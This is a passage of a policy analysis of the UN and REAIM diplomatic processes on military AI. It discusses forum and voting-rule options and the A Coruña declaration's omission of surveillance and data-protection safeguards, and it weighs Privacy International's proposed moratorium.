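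Participants in the exchanges spent one hour on proposals for norms, according to Joris and colleagues. Klare reports that the measures under discussion ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants did not agree on any of these measures, but they largely agreed to keep talking.

Most states wanted a new UN process, according to Just Security, and many favoured an open-ended working group. Such a group is open to every UN member, usually meets over several years and can recommend measures to the General Assembly. Some delegations wanted it to focus on a few subjects, such as confidence-building or the design of responsible systems. China supported a new process. Russia proposed the UN Disarmament Commission, which also includes every member but works by consensus. The United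 States did not attend. Earlier in the year it had opposed discussing new technologies in the Disarmament Commission, which could then meet only informally.

The voting rule probably matters more than the forum. If a working group decides by majority, it can finish a text without the main military powers, which may then ignore it. If it needs consensus, those powers are more likely to take part, but they can block any result. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might attract the United States and Russia. Judging by the CCW, the group would then probably take several years to produce a cautious text.

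The timing was also awkward because the First Committee met in October, before the CCW had decided the future of its expert group. Governments therefore risked creating a second process that covered the same ground, when small delegations already struggle to follow UN talks on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space.

On 30 October the First Committee adopted a third resolution on military AI from South Korea and the Netherlands, with 171 states in favour. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The term suggests talks that are more regular than the June exchanges but do not negotiate recommendations, as a working group would. This seems a reasonable next step, given how little states agree on the subject.

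In October UNIDIR also announced a forum for people from "every relevant sector" at its new centre, and an initiative on the misuse of AI by armed groups, according to ABC News. The forum can bring companies and researchers together with officials but cannot make decisions for states, and Just Security notes that the centre is no substitute for an intergovernmental process.

Kenya announced during the June exchanges that it will host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027, though some observers had expected A Coruña to be the last. The UN now offers its own dialogue, so Kenya will need to give governments a reason to attend. Just Security suggests giving countries of the global south better access to the people who develop the technology. RSIS proposes that future summits stop producing outcome documents and work on putting guardrails into practice. Both ideas would suit a first summit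 in Africa, where only four states have endorsed the A Coruña text.

The declaration does not call for a permanent forum, probably because it was hard to agree on where to put one. The idea itself was unlikely to be too controversial, since 171 states have now voted for a structured dialogue. But many governments would have resisted a permanent body under REAIM because they prefer the UN, while the United States rejects a UN role. The endorsing states could have supported a UN forum in one sentence of paragraph 3, where they only "note" resolution 80/58. The United States would have objected, but it did not endorse the declaration anyway.

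### Surveillance and policing

The declaration mentions human rights law once, in paragraph 8, and does not mention privacy, surveillance or the police. In paragraph 17, the only one on data, the states want stronger protection against tampering and leaks. This protects an army's data from its enemies, but does not protect the people whose faces, phone calls and movements the army has recorded.

This gap worries human rights groups. Joris and colleagues were criticizing the June exchanges, but much of their criticism also applies to the declaration. Military AI often depends on biometric records and on patterns of movement and communication that governments gather through mass surveillance. Delegates in Geneva largely treated such datasets as ordinary technical inputs. Joris and colleagues argue that collecting them requires a legal basis and must be necessary and proportionate.

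Apart from paragraph 8, the declaration's operative paragraphs contain nothing about whose photographs a state may use for facial recognition, how long it may keep them or who may receive them. For example, an endorsing state might put facial-recognition cameras at army checkpoints in a restless border province and train the software on identity-card photographs of the whole population. The system might identify a few armed fighters, and the army might later share the records with the police, who use them to find people who attended a protest. The army could have tested the software, trained its operators, kept an audit trail and protected the data from hackers. Paragraph 8 would still apply. Such uses are relevant to REAIM, since governments discussed police work and border security at its Latin American consultation.

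Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) proposes a much stricter approach. The group wants governments to stop using "national security" as a blanket excuse and to show that each military AI system is lawful, necessary, proportionate and subject to independent oversight. It also calls for a moratorium on AI in the use of force, including decision-support systems, until there are international rules and effective safeguards. Until then, companies would have to stop supplying such systems. They would also have to explain which personal data their military products process and on what legal basis.

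The demand for a legal basis is easier to defend than the moratorium. A moratorium on all decision support for the use of force would also stop software that warns a targeting officer about a nearby hospital. Governments at war would almost certainly ignore the moratorium. An army can explain why it holds someone's photograph without giving up any weapon, although it may have to keep some details secret.

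Joris and colleagues suggest that governments build on their existing rules for civilian AI, such as the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. These contain useful principles, but the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes and the convention excludes national defence, so governments would have to extend the principles to their armed forces. The declaration would have been a convenient place to start, since most of the endorsing states belong to the Council of Europe.

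Several states might not have endorsed the declaration if it had included wording on surveillance, because their intelligence agencies collect data on a large scale. But the drafters kept human rights law in paragraph 8 even though it is also contentious, as India's objections show.

In paragraph 17 of the Seoul Blueprint, states acknowledged the need for further discussion of data protection and of how armed forces collect, store, process, exchange and delete data. That mild wording did not prevent 61 states from supporting the Blueprint. The A Coruña declaration could have turned it into a practical recommendation, as it did with legal reviews, but it leaves the subject out, and 16 fewer states have endorsed the declaration.
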